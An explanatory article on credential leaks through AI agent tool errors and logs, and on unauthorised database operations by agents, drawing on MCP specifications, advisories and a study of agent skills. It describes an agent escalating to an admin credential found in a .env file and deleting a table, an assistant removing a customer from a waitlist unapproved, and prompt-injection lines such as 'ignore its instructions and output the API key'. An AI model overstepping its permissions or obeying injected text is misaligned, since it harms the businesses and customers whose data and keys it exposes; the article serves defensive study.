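# Credential Leaks Through AI Agent Error Messages and Unauthorised Database Operations by AI Agents

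## Agents, tools, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The program acts through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a database query, a shell command or an outgoing email. Many tools need a credential, meaning a string or file that proves identity or grants access, such as a password or an API key. This arrangement can let credentials leak, often through a failing tool's error messages, and can let agents read, change or delete data without permission. Both problems are older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists the unauthorised release and the unauthorised modification of information among the basic kinds of security violation. With agents,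 the text a tool returns, including error messages, also affects what the program does next.

### One tool call from start to finish

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The shop keeps its records in PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, in three tables: customers, orders and payments. A program on the shop's server (the application) gives the model three tools. `run_query` runs a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. `run_command` runs a shell command on the server; a developer added it so that the agent could search the shop's returns policy, a folder of text files. `send_reply` emails the customer. The shop's owner wants the agent to look up the orders of the customer who has written in, and to correct a delivery address when that customer asks.

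To use one of these tools, the model only produces a structured request, and other code performs the operation, according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. If a customer asks where order 4417 is, for example, the model can request a lookup of that order, and other code runs it.

1. The application sends the model the customer's email together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the form its inputs must take.
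2. The model returns a block of structured text that names `run_query` and supplies the input `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417`. A flag on the response shows that the model has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The application extracts that input, connects to the database with the shop's password and runs the query.
4. The database returns "shipped". The application puts this into a result block and sends the model a new request, which holds the original messages, the model's own response and the result.
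5. The model either requests another tool, in which case the cycle repeats, or produces its final text and the loop ends.

Step 4 places the result in the context window, the text that the model can read when it produces its next output. The model receives a tool's description and results but never its code, so the database password normally stays on the server, as long as no result contains it. If one does, the application sends the password to the company hosting the model with every later request, because each request includes the whole conversation, unless someone removes it.

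Errors take the same route. The sample code in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* returns the error text from a failed connection to a weather service as an ordinary result, marked as an error. This lets the model explain the failure to the user or correct its own request. When a required input is missing, Claude will typically try two or three corrected versions before it gives up. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data, also recommends that applications pass errors from failed tool runs to the model. Its conventions matter because it is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million a month.

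### Credentials and where programs keep them

Agent skills are installable packages of instructions and scripts for agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials it found in skills into nine types. The support agent depends on three of these types.

An API key is a string that authenticates a program's requests to an outside service. The shop's application needs one to call the model. Many providers start their keys with a recognisable prefix, such as "AKIA" for Amazon's cloud, which helps both attackers and defenders find leaked keys in text.

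OAuth 2.0 lets the owner of an account give a program access to part of that account without sharing the password. The program receives an OAuth token, whose scope is the set of resources and operations it permits. The shop's token lets the application send mail from the support mailbox and do nothing else there.

The third credential is a database connection string, a single line containing everything a program needs to connect to a database. Prisma, a maker of database software, sets out a format in which the address can include the user name and password, as in `postgresql://support_app:PASSWORD@db.shop.example:5432/shop`. A program that reports the address it failed to reach may therefore print the password too.

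In that line, `support_app` is a role. PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* defines a role as either a database user or a group of users, depending on how an administrator sets it up. Roles can own tables, grant other roles privileges on them, and belong to other roles whose privileges they then share. Of the role's name and password, only the password is secret. In the example, the developer was in a hurry and let `support_app` read and change every row in all three tables. A second role, `shop_admin`, owns the tables and can delete them.

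A developer can give a program a key by writing it directly into the source code, but every copy of the code then contains the key. A common alternative is an environment variable, a named value that the program receives from the operating system when it starts. Configuration files such as `.env` or `.aws/credentials` can also hold credentials. A secret store is a separate service that keeps credentials encrypted and releases them to programs that can prove their identity. This keeps credentials out of stray files, although a program still has the plain value in memory once it has fetched it. The shop's server has a `.env` file containing the connection string for `support_app`, which the application loads at start-up, and the one for `shop_admin`, which a maintenance script needs once a month.

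Credentials are also riskier when they last a long time or when many programs share them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first in its trial list of ten MCP risks, and named hard-coded credentials and long-lived tokens among the causes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect badly, share between agents or never change. An attacker with such a key acts under a trusted identity, so monitoring that looks for unfamiliar identities may miss the intrusion.

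### Identity, permission and intention

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated authorisation with an airline, where a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list. Both employees might log in with the same kind of password, but the system gives them different permissions. In the shop, PostgreSQL authenticates the application by the password in the connection string and treats it as the role `support_app`. It then checks each command against that role's privileges.

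The password and permission checks don't test whether a command does what anyone intended. Suppose the model writes an SQL command to correct the delivery address on order 4417 but leaves out the WHERE clause that limits the change to that order. Every order in the shop now has the same delivery address. The database worked correctly in accepting the command, because the password was right and the role had permission to update the table.

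Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" for anything that happens against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also breaks the system's own rules. In this sense, an unauthorised operation is a read or write that the responsible person did not permit, even if the technical checks allowed it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), drawing on an ABC News report, described an August 2026 incident in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also took another customer off a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. The agent needed permission from at least two people, the user and whoever ran the booking system, so the user's approval alone would not have been enough.

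Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should check every access to every object, and they were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk with a scenario in which an organisation connects a customer-support agent to a third-party scheduling component and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to call account-management functions that should require a fresh check for each request. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

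### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The oldest remedy is what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, the rule that a program or user should hold only the privileges the job requires. They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Under this rule, `support_app` could read orders and change the address column but would have no access to payments. The rule would not stop a command that overwrites every address, because changing addresses is part of the job.

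Least privilege is hard to maintain when tools acquire permissions that no one deliberately gave them. Chen and colleagues point out that many agent skills run directly on the user's machine, where they can reach environment variables, configuration files and the network without requesting access. This is called ambient authority, meaning that a program inherits access to everything its host process can reach. The shop's `run_command` tool works this way. The developer intended it for searching policy documents, but its shell commands run under the application's own account, so they can also open `.env`, which contains the administrator's password.

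A program that acts on requests from people with less authority than it has can be made to misuse that authority. The software architect Norman Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

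Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. Barring the compiler from writing output to its own directory could block any users who had legitimate access to files there, and a list of forbidden names would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer and another from the company, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to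 the billing records would not have a capability for those files.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts at a customer's request but with the shop's authority. If a customer asks for the address on someone else's order, the query runs as `support_app`, and the database cannot detect that the request came from a stranger. An order number, like Hardy's file name, identifies a record but proves nothing about the person who supplies it. The Model Context Protocol documentation makes the same distinction for identifiers that tools return to a model, such as a shopping basket number, and advises servers to check the caller's authority each time they receive one.

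Prompt injection makes this position harder to defend. The term dates from 2022 and refers to text that makes a model follow instructions other than those of its user or operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. This is indirect injection, since the applicant never has access to the system. Anyone who can email the shop's support address could try the same. The attack can work because developers combine their instructions and the outside material in one prompt, and the model predicts the next piece of text from the whole prompt, with no enforced boundary between the two. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, but programmers can cure it by sending commands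 and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent cure and calls them "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call, and to limit the tools accordingly.

### From a failed connection to lost data

In a running agent, leaked credentials can lead to unauthorised database operations, and vice versa. Suppose the shop's database stops responding. The code behind `run_query` raises an error that contains the full connection string, and the application returns it to the model as a tool result. The password for `support_app` is now in the context window and probably in the application's logs, and a careless call to `send_reply` could send it to a customer. Anyone who obtains the password can do whatever the role can do until someone changes it, so the harm from the leak depends on the role's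 permissions.

The sequence can also run the other way. A week later, an administrator changes the password and forgets to update the application. The resulting error contains no secret, only a message that the login failed. The customer is still waiting for an answer and the agent has a shell, so it searches the server for working connection details, finds the `.env` file, and connects as `shop_admin`. No attacker is involved, and every step resembles ordinary troubleshooting. If the agent then decides that a damaged table is causing the problem and issues a command to delete it, the command succeeds because `shop_admin` owns the table, and the orders are lost. The database would have refused the same command from `support_app`, which does not own the table.

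## How secrets enter error messages and reach the model

Credentials get into error messages when code reports a failure by repeating the request or the settings behind it. Programmers include this detail because it helps them find the fault. An ordinary program sends the message to a log or a screen, but an agent application often sends it to the model too, then stores it and resends it with the rest of the conversation.

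### How a secret gets into the text

When an operation fails, most programming languages raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and usually includes an error message. An API key can get into that message through a web address. Some services accept the key as part of the address, and Requests, a popular Python library for calling web services, can include the whole address in its exception when a service returns an error. The library has no way to identify which part of the address is secret.

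Database drivers, the libraries that connect programs to databases, usually leave passwords out of their error messages. When a PostgreSQL server refuses a connection, the standard client library reports the host, the port and the reason, but not the password. SQLAlchemy, a Python toolkit for databases, replaces the password with three asterisks when it displays a connection string. PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages* (2026), a page from a company that sells controls for agent tools, gives an example in which a Python driver for PostgreSQL prints the full connection string, including the password, but the driver does not normally do this. More often the leak comes from code that a developer wrote around the driver, such as a line that prints "could not connect to" followed by the connection string.

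Masking can also fail when a program misreads the address. Suppose the shop's database password is `blue@fish` and the developer pastes it into the connection string without encoding the `@`. PostgreSQL's library takes `blue` as the password and `fish@db.shop.example` as the host. When it can't find that host, it includes the name in the error message, exposing half the password.

Many services expect the key in a header, a labelled line sent with a web request, and debugging options often print all the headers. Aikido (2026), a security company, described this fault in mcp-grafana, which connects agents to the Grafana monitoring software. With debugging switched on, versions 0.3.0 to 0.15.0 logged complete outgoing requests, including the token for the server's Grafana account. Anyone who could read the log could act as that account. Version 0.15.1 fixed the fault. A remote service can also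 expose the key by repeating parts of the request in its error text. Sim, which makes an open-source tool for building agent workflows, says this happens often.

Error messages can also expose secrets by repeating commands. If a Python script passes a connection string to a backup program as a command-line argument and the backup fails, the exception can include the entire command. A stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the moment of failure, reveals less by default. Python's standard trace shows lines of source code without the values of variables, so it exposes a key only if a developer typed the key into one of those lines. Some debugging tools also show the values. An environment dump is worse because it prints every environment variable. In the shop, the support agent could produce one by running `env` while investigating a failed connection.

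The secret may also come from the tool request itself. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that some MCP tools have users type their credentials into the chat, for the model to pass on as tool inputs. Any code that logs those inputs then logs the credentials. Corgea, another security company, found such logging in dbt-mcp, a server for the data-processing tool dbt. The server wrote the raw inputs of each call to its log, and wrote them again if the call failed. According to GitLab's advisory database, the inputs could include credentials, and with file logging on they stayed on disk until someone deleted them. The developers fixed this in version 1.17.1. GitLab rates the severity as low because an attacker needs access to the machine. GitLab also lists n8n-mcp, a server for the automation tool n8n, which passed bearer tokens and API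 keys from tool inputs to its logger. One of its tools manages credentials, so that tool's inputs would routinely contain them.

### Two old weaknesses

Security engineers have long known that error messages and logs can leak secrets. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software faults maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes entries for error messages that contain sensitive information (CWE-209) and for sensitive information in log files (CWE-532). OWASP's list of the main risks to web applications had an entry for improper error handling in 2004, and the 2025 edition still includes CWE-209 under a broader heading. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 902 published vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-209.

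MITRE distinguishes error messages that a program's own code writes from those that come from its environment, such as the language interpreter. Developers do not directly control the second kind, so the shop's tools may pass on a library message that reveals too much, even if the developer writes the tools' own messages carefully.

An error message can help an attacker even if it doesn't contain a password. In one of MITRE's examples, a web page responds to a failed database connection by naming the configuration file to check. An attacker who learns the file's location still needs a way to read it. The shop's support agent has one, because `run_command` can open any file the application can.

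MITRE advises developers to include in error messages only the minimal details useful to the intended audience. They can log further detail, but never passwords. The intended audience for an agent tool's errors is hard to define, because the model receives the error first and may repeat it in output to a customer, a colleague or another program.

### Which errors the model sees

The Model Context Protocol has two ways of reporting a failed tool call: protocol errors and tool execution errors (*Tools* page, version of 28 July 2026).

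A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request or the server, such as a request for a tool that does not exist. The server sends it as an error in JSON-RPC, the protocol's message format. The client, the part of the AI application that communicates with tool servers, receives the error, and its code determines what happens next.

A tool execution error means the tool could not complete the request, for example because a date was in the wrong format or an outside service failed. The server returns an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text.

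The protocol recommends passing tool execution errors to the model. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, but these are less likely to help the model recover.

Until late 2025 the specification was unclear about invalid inputs. *Return tool argument validation failures as tool execution errors*, a change to the protocol's Ruby developer kit, explains that three earlier versions of the specification listed "Invalid arguments" among protocol errors and "Invalid input data" among tool execution errors. A developer could reasonably have reported a badly formed date as either. In August 2025 the developer fredericbarthelet (2025) formally proposed, in *SEP-1303*, amending the protocol to make all such failures tool execution errors.

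The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool. The tool description can specify that dates be written as day, month and year, but the standard format for describing inputs cannot require a date to be in the future. Suppose the model submits 12 December 2024 when the current date is 8 August 2025. Under the old arrangement, the server could return a protocol error reading "Invalid params", which might never reach the model, and the model would repeat its mistake. Under the new one, the server returns a tool result that includes the rule and the current date, and the model submits 12 December 2025 instead.

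fredericbarthelet reported that the coding tool Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when a user left out the year, and repeated the same failed call three times. The proposal has no measurements to support its claim of a significant improvement in completed tasks, although the mechanism is plausible. It took effect in the version of 25 November 2025. It does not discuss what else an error might contain, but its effect is to send more error text to the model.

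The current specification also requires servers to sanitise their tool outputs. The protocol's own developer kits do this to different degrees, so whether a fault exposes a secret can depend on the programming language.

In the Python kit, the outcome depends on which exception the tool raises. The Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* page describes three cases:

- If the developer raises a `ToolError`, the model receives the developer's text.
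- If the developer raises an `MCPError`, the client receives the text as a protocol error, and the kit forwards it without removing anything.
- If the code fails in a way the developer did not plan for, the model receives only "Error executing tool" and the tool's name. The full stack trace goes to the server's log.

The TypeScript kit has no such barrier for unplanned failures. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, it catches nearly any exception that a tool raises and puts its message into the text that the model reads. Any connection string in that message would therefore enter the model's context window.

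In April 2026, lexwhiting's *fix: do not expose internal error details to clients* proposed giving the TypeScript kit a barrier like the one in Python. Unplanned failures would produce the text "Internal error", and developers would use a separate `ToolError` for messages meant for the model. One of its examples is an exception whose entire text is a PostgreSQL address containing a password. The guide for version 2 of the kit, which covers the July 2026 protocol, still describes exception messages going to the model.

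### Standard output and standard error

Tools that run other programs can pass on secrets without raising an exception. A program normally writes its results to standard output and its warnings and diagnostics to standard error. The shop's `run_command` returns both to the model, because the explanation for a failed command is usually in standard error. The model therefore also receives diagnostic text written for a developer at a terminal. For example, if the agent tests a web service with the command-line program curl in verbose mode, curl prints the request headers to standard error, including any key they contain.

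When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the client starts it as a separate program and exchanges protocol messages with it over standard input and standard output. The server must not write anything else to standard output, so developers have to send temporary debugging messages to standard error. The Model Context Protocol allows the client to capture, forward or ignore standard error, so whether the model sees these messages depends on the application.

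In *fix: log expected tool failures as WARNING, drop tracebacks*, sergeykad reported that FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, printed a full stack trace to standard error for every failed tool call, even when the developer had raised the error on purpose.

The protocol also has a logging feature that lets a server send log messages to the client. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page, since July 2026 a server may send these messages only for requests in which the client asks for them. New servers should instead write to standard error or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces and logs from many programs. Existing servers have at least twelve months before the feature is removed.

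Keeping an exception out of the tool result can move a secret from an error message (CWE-209) to a log file (CWE-532). The Python kit hides unexpected exceptions from the model but writes their stack traces to the log. If someone later asks a coding agent to find out why the server is failing, the agent will probably open that log.

### One failed call, line by line

Suppose the shop adds a fourth tool, `track_parcel`, which asks a courier where a parcel is. The developer builds it as a small MCP server with the Python kit. The courier expects its API key in the web address, and the shop's key is `ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4`, an invented value. The central part of the tool looks like this:

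```python
try:
    response = requests.get(COURIER_URL, params={"parcel": parcel, "key": COURIER_KEY})
    response.raise_for_status()
except requests.RequestException as e:
    raise ToolError(f"Courier lookup failed: {e}")
```

A customer writes to ask where order 4417 is. The agent finds in the database that the order has shipped as parcel PX20931, and requests `track_parcel` with that number. The courier's service is down for maintenance, and Requests raises an exception:

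```text
HTTPError: 503 Server Error: Service Unavailable for url:
https://api.courier.example/v1/track?parcel=PX20931&key=ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4
```

The code 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. Nothing is wrong with the key, and it will work again when the courier's service returns.

The last two lines of the developer's code catch the exception and raise a `ToolError`. The developer wanted the model to know what had gone wrong, and `{e}` inserts the full text of the exception into the message. If the developer had not caught the exception, the Python kit would have treated it as an unplanned failure and hidden its text from the model. The server now returns this result:

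```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Error executing tool track_parcel: Courier lookup failed: 503 Server Error: Service Unavailable for url: https://api.courier.example/v1/track?parcel=PX20931&key=ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4"
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model. The model treats the 503 as a temporary fault and requests the lookup again. The lookup fails in the same way, so the context window now contains the key twice.

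The model then requests `send_reply` with a message telling the customer that the order has shipped, that the courier's tracking service is not responding, and that they can try again later at `https://api.courier.example/v1/track?parcel=PX20931&key=ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4`. The model includes the address because it resembles a tracking link the customer could use. Another model, or the same model on another day, might leave the address out or recognise the key, but the shop has no check to keep the key out of replies.

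When the courier's service is back online, the link works. The customer sees the parcel's location and also has the shop's key. If the courier accepts the same key for bookings, the customer can book deliveries at the shop's expense.

### Where the key is now

Sim observes that secrets usually leak after a program has copied them somewhere, and seldom at the moment when the program first reads them. In the example, one failed lookup can leave copies of the courier's key in all of these places:

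| Place | How the key gets there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool server's log | The server records the failed call | Administrators, and users of any central log system |
| The shop's record of the conversation | The application saves every message and tool result | Staff who review conversations |
| The model provider | Each later request includes the earlier results | The provider, for as long as it keeps requests |
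| A tracing service | The developer records model inputs and outputs to find faults | Developers, and the company that runs the service |
| The agent's memory | The agent saves notes for later conversations | Any later conversation that loads the notes |
| Another agent | The support agent hands over the case with its history | Everyone the other agent works for |
| The customer's mailbox | The reply contains the address | The customer, and anyone who receives a forwarded copy |

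Not every system makes every copy, but tracing is common. According to PolicyLayer, most tools for monitoring language models record complete inputs and outputs unless the developer sets up redaction, which finds secrets in text and removes or masks them.

Conversation logs saved on a personal computer, and any secrets in them, can be easy to read. Trail of Bits found in April 2025 that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf kept these logs in files that every account on the machine could open. Malicious software could search for such files in predictable places, and automatic backups could copy them to a cloud service.

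Memory and shared context can keep a key available after the conversation in which it leaked. Sim describes a workflow that writes a failed call's result to a file, which a later run reads as ordinary data. OWASP's *MCP Top 10* has a separate entry for context shared between tasks, users or agents, because information from one can reach another.

If the shop discovers the leak, the reliable remedy is to have the courier cancel the key and issue a new one. Deleting the email or the log entry is not enough, because the other copies remain.

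### How someone can retrieve the key

Even if the model had left the address out of its reply, the key would still be in the context window, and an innocent question could lead the model to reveal it. The customer might ask the shop for the exact error message to forward to the courier. The request sounds reasonable, so the model may well comply.

An attacker can make the same request through prompt injection. An email might contain a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to end its reply with the latest technical error "for accessibility purposes". The shop's staff would see nothing unusual in the email, and the agent's reply would go straight to the attacker.

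Starting a fresh conversation for each email helps only against keys that leaked earlier, and only if the agent has no memory of past cases. An attacker can still cause a new leak with a single email that gives a made-up parcel number and asks for the error text. The agent looks up the number, the courier returns an error, and Requests raises an exception that contains the address and key. Attackers have long provoked errors in this way. For example, MITRE lists an older vulnerability in which a program revealed a password when someone triggered certain database errors.

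According to MCP01, OWASP's entry on mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets, attackers can use prompt injection, compromised context or debug traces to retrieve tokens stored in model memory or protocol logs.

There is little evidence of the complete sequence, though the individual steps are much better documented. PolicyLayer wrote that, as of April 2026, it had found no named public incident in which a tool returned a live key in a stack trace and an agent then leaked it into a public transcript. It added that incident reports tend to describe where the credentials ended up without naming the tool error that put them there. Such incidents could therefore exist without being recognisable from public reports.

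### Published advisories

The clearest case is mcp-searxng, an MCP server that lets agents search the web through SearXNG, a search engine that organisations can run themselves. Some installations require a user name and password, which the administrator includes in the URL stored in the `SEARXNG_URL` environment variable. DevGuard's *GHSA-hjwh-xvfw-qrwj* (2026), an advisory of 19 August, reports that version 1.11.0 of mcp-searxng exposed these credentials in several ways.

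At start-up, the server printed the full address to standard error. When a client connected, the server sent the address as an MCP log message. If the address failed a validity check, the server put it into the error text, logged that text with a stack trace, and returned it to the client.

The advisory demonstrates the last of these with fake credentials in an `ftp:` address, a type the server does not support. A request for an ordinary web search then produced an error containing the user name and password. This was a protocol error, so the client received it, but whether it reached the model would depend on the client.

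The project already had a function that removed credentials from addresses, but the developers had not applied it in these places. The server's public description also marked `SEARXNG_URL` as not secret. The advisory gives the fault a severity of 5.5 out of 10 and lists all versions before 1.12.0 as affected. The July 2026 logging rules should prevent the unrequested log message, but they would not remove the copies in standard error and the returned error.

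Applications use LiteLLM, a library and gateway, to reach many model providers, so it handles the keys for all of them. Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM's health check, a web address that reports whether the connected models are working. When a check failed, the error response could include the headers of LiteLLM's request to the provider, with the API key unmasked. An attacker could trigger such failures, but Snyk notes that a successful attack also required access to the network traffic. Version 1.80.11 fixed the fault.

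GitLab's *CVE-2025-0330* (2025) reports an earlier fault in which LiteLLM 1.52.1 leaked the keys for Langfuse, a tracing service, when it failed to read a team's settings. Those keys could give access to the Langfuse project that stored all the requests. Any credential that had passed through a prompt or a tool result would also be stored there, so one error could expose secrets from many unrelated conversations.

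LiteLLM's attempts at masking have failed too. GitLab's *CVE-2024-9606* (2025) reports that versions before 1.44.12 masked only the first five characters of an API key in logs. Those may be the easiest five to guess, because many providers begin their keys with a standard prefix. Snyk's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.15)* (2026) describes expired session keys appearing in the login errors of other users' sessions. A thief can use an expired key only if an administrator, or someone in control of an administrator's account, reactivates the session.

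### Useful errors and safe errors

The advice to MCP developers is to write detailed error messages. In the Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript, a tool that cannot find a note returns a list of existing notes so that the model can choose one. This is harmless for public notes, but if the shop's developer copied the pattern for orders, a customer who mistyped an order number could receive other people's order numbers. MITRE, by contrast, warns against messages that reveal even whether a particular user account exists.

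The Model Context Protocol guide for Python suggests deciding whether to show the model an error by asking "could a smarter model have avoided this?" The guide applies this test inconsistently, since it also recommends telling the model when an outside service times out, which no model could have avoided. More importantly, the test covers only whether an error is useful, and a useful error can still contain a secret, as the courier's 503 did when it included the key in the same line of text.

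Error messages can usually be useful without exposing credentials. A model does not need the courier's key to decide whether to try again. The fix suggested in the mcp-searxng advisory would leave out the address but still report that it uses an unsupported protocol, which is enough for someone to correct the setting.

The conflict is harder to avoid with information about how a system works. If the model misspells a column name in a database query, the most helpful error includes the misspelled name and perhaps suggests the right one. The same error helps an attacker work out how the database is arranged. Hiding it protects the database, but the agent may then guess repeatedly or give up, which SEP-1303 was meant to prevent.

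Hiding errors also causes problems for developers. A reviewer of lexwhiting's proposal, travisbreaks, pointed out that developers could not match the text "Internal error" to an entry in the server's log, and that under the proposed design the server might not log the failure at all. Existing programs that look for particular words in an error would stop working. The reviewer also questioned whether the kit's own protocol errors were always safe to pass on, since other code might build them from file paths or connection strings.

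## How often agent tools expose credentials

The published advisories show that agent tools can leak credentials, but not how many do. The most detailed count so far comes from Chen and colleagues, who took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace for agent skills, on 12 February 2026. They randomly sampled 10% of its 170,226 current and past skills. Of the 17,022 skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials.

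They counted a leak if a skill exposed a credential to a recipient or channel that its stated purpose did not declare or require. For example, a weather skill may send its API key to the weather service, but it does not need to print the key.

### From 17,022 skills to 520

The researchers first searched each skill's written instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as key prefixes, the text `postgres://` and commands that read environment variables. This left 8,679 skills, many of which only mentioned credentials in passing. They then counted a mention in the instructions only if the nearby text included an instruction to do something with the credential, such as send or log it, or used wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to coax out a secret. They counted a credential in the code only if it was an input to a function that sends data over a network or writes to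 a log or file. These tests left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate skill in an isolated container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They planted fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and, where a skill accepted them, its inputs. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill so that they could trace it in network traffic, undeclared files or the program's output. Each skill ran six times, three on an ordinary task and three with an attack in the material it read, such as a web page telling the agent to ignore its instructions and output the API key. The researchers kept the 1,427 skills that leaked a credential in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run.

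Skills also transmit credentials in legitimate requests to outside services, so three of the researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged most of the skills harmless (907) and the rest negligent (437) or malicious (83). Their average agreement score was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| When the credential appeared | Harmless | Negligent | Malicious | Total |
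|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an attack run, and in at most one ordinary run | 0 | 237 | 0 | 237 |
| In an attack run and at least two ordinary runs | 0 | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| In at least two ordinary runs and no attack run | 907 | 181 | 11 | 1,099 |
| All flagged skills | 907 | 437 | 83 | 1,427 |

Of the 520 leaking skills, 283 (1.7% of the sample) leaked in at least two ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues also state that 466 leak during normal execution. The two figures can both be right only if at least 183 of the 237 skills in the top row leaked in exactly one ordinary run, and the paper does not report how many did. For now, 1.7% is the safer estimate of the share of skills that leak repeatedly without an attacker.

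The count of 237 skills in the top row also depends partly on how Claude Code behaves, since most of the evidence against those skills relies on the agent obeying hostile text. An agent that resisted such text better would have produced a lower count from the same skills.

### What the skills leaked

The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues, of which 1,371 were in negligent skills. Chen and colleagues sorted those 1,371 into four types, and a skill can have more than one.

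| Type of negligent leak | Issues | Share of 1,371 | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure (console logs, debug output, service responses) | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials (in code, documentation or configuration) | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Insecure storage (in command-line arguments or web addresses) | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Artifact leakage (in temporary files, caches or command histories) | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

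Information exposure makes up 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills. It usually happens because a developer prints a value while testing and forgets to remove the line. For instance, a Google Workspace skill printed the user's OAuth access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Claude Code adds such output to the context window. In an example of artifact leakage, a skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder, which every account on the machine can read on most Unix systems.

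The results are similar when counted by skill. Of the 520 affected skills, 394 (75.8%) exposed credentials through standard output or logs, 97 exposed them through files, and 68 sent them to an attacker. Some skills did more than one of these.

One malicious skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. Most of the 83 malicious skills did more than steal keys. Of these 83, 55 contained code for running an attacker's commands on the machine, and about a third of the 83 combined several kinds of attack.

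Web scraping skills make up 17.1% of the affected skills, and skills written in Python make up 60%. These figures do not show that either group is riskier than other skills, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many scraping or Python skills were in the whole sample. Python is also a very common language for this kind of work.

They also conclude that 76.3% of the cases can be detected only by reading the instructions and the code together. That seems too strong, because they had picked out 2,958 of the 3,156 candidates by analysing code alone, and anyone who reads a script can see a line that prints a token. The instructions matter more for deciding whether sending a credential somewhere is part of what the skill is meant to do.

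### The share that comes from error messages

Information exposure, which covers everything from a forgotten test line to a service's response, affected 352 skills, or 2.1% of the sample. Leaks through error messages make up an unknown share of this category because Chen and colleagues did not count them separately.

Their method would also have missed many such leaks. The filter looked for a credential passed directly to a function that prints, logs or sends it. In the shop's `track_parcel` tool, the line that returns the error inserts only `{e}`, the text of the exception, and does not refer to a key. The filter might still have kept the tool because another line sends the key to the courier, but the leak would then have appeared only if the courier's service failed during one of six short runs.

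The fake credentials probably had the opposite effect. Real services reject fake keys, so skills that contacted real services would have failed to log in more often than in ordinary use. Those failures would have triggered some error messages that users rarely see, and stopped other skills before they reached the code that leaks credentials.

Other gaps suggest an undercount of leaks in general. The code analysis did not track secrets that a program copied into another variable before sending them. For languages other than Python and JavaScript, it used only simple keyword matching. Each container had a two-minute time limit, so slow or rarely used parts of a skill may never have run.

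### Secrets that survive their removal

After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills. It is less clear how many of the hardcoded credentials were removed, because the paper gives the share of cases fixed as 91.6% but also refers to 107 repositories that removed their credentials, which would be all the affected repositories.

Deleting credentials from the original repository did not remove them from its forks, which are separate copies that developers control and often use to build on a project. The researchers found the removed credentials in more than 50 forks. Malicious code also spread through forks. One payload reached 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 different skill names. When someone reported a trading skill that carried the payload, a search by name found only four remaining forks.

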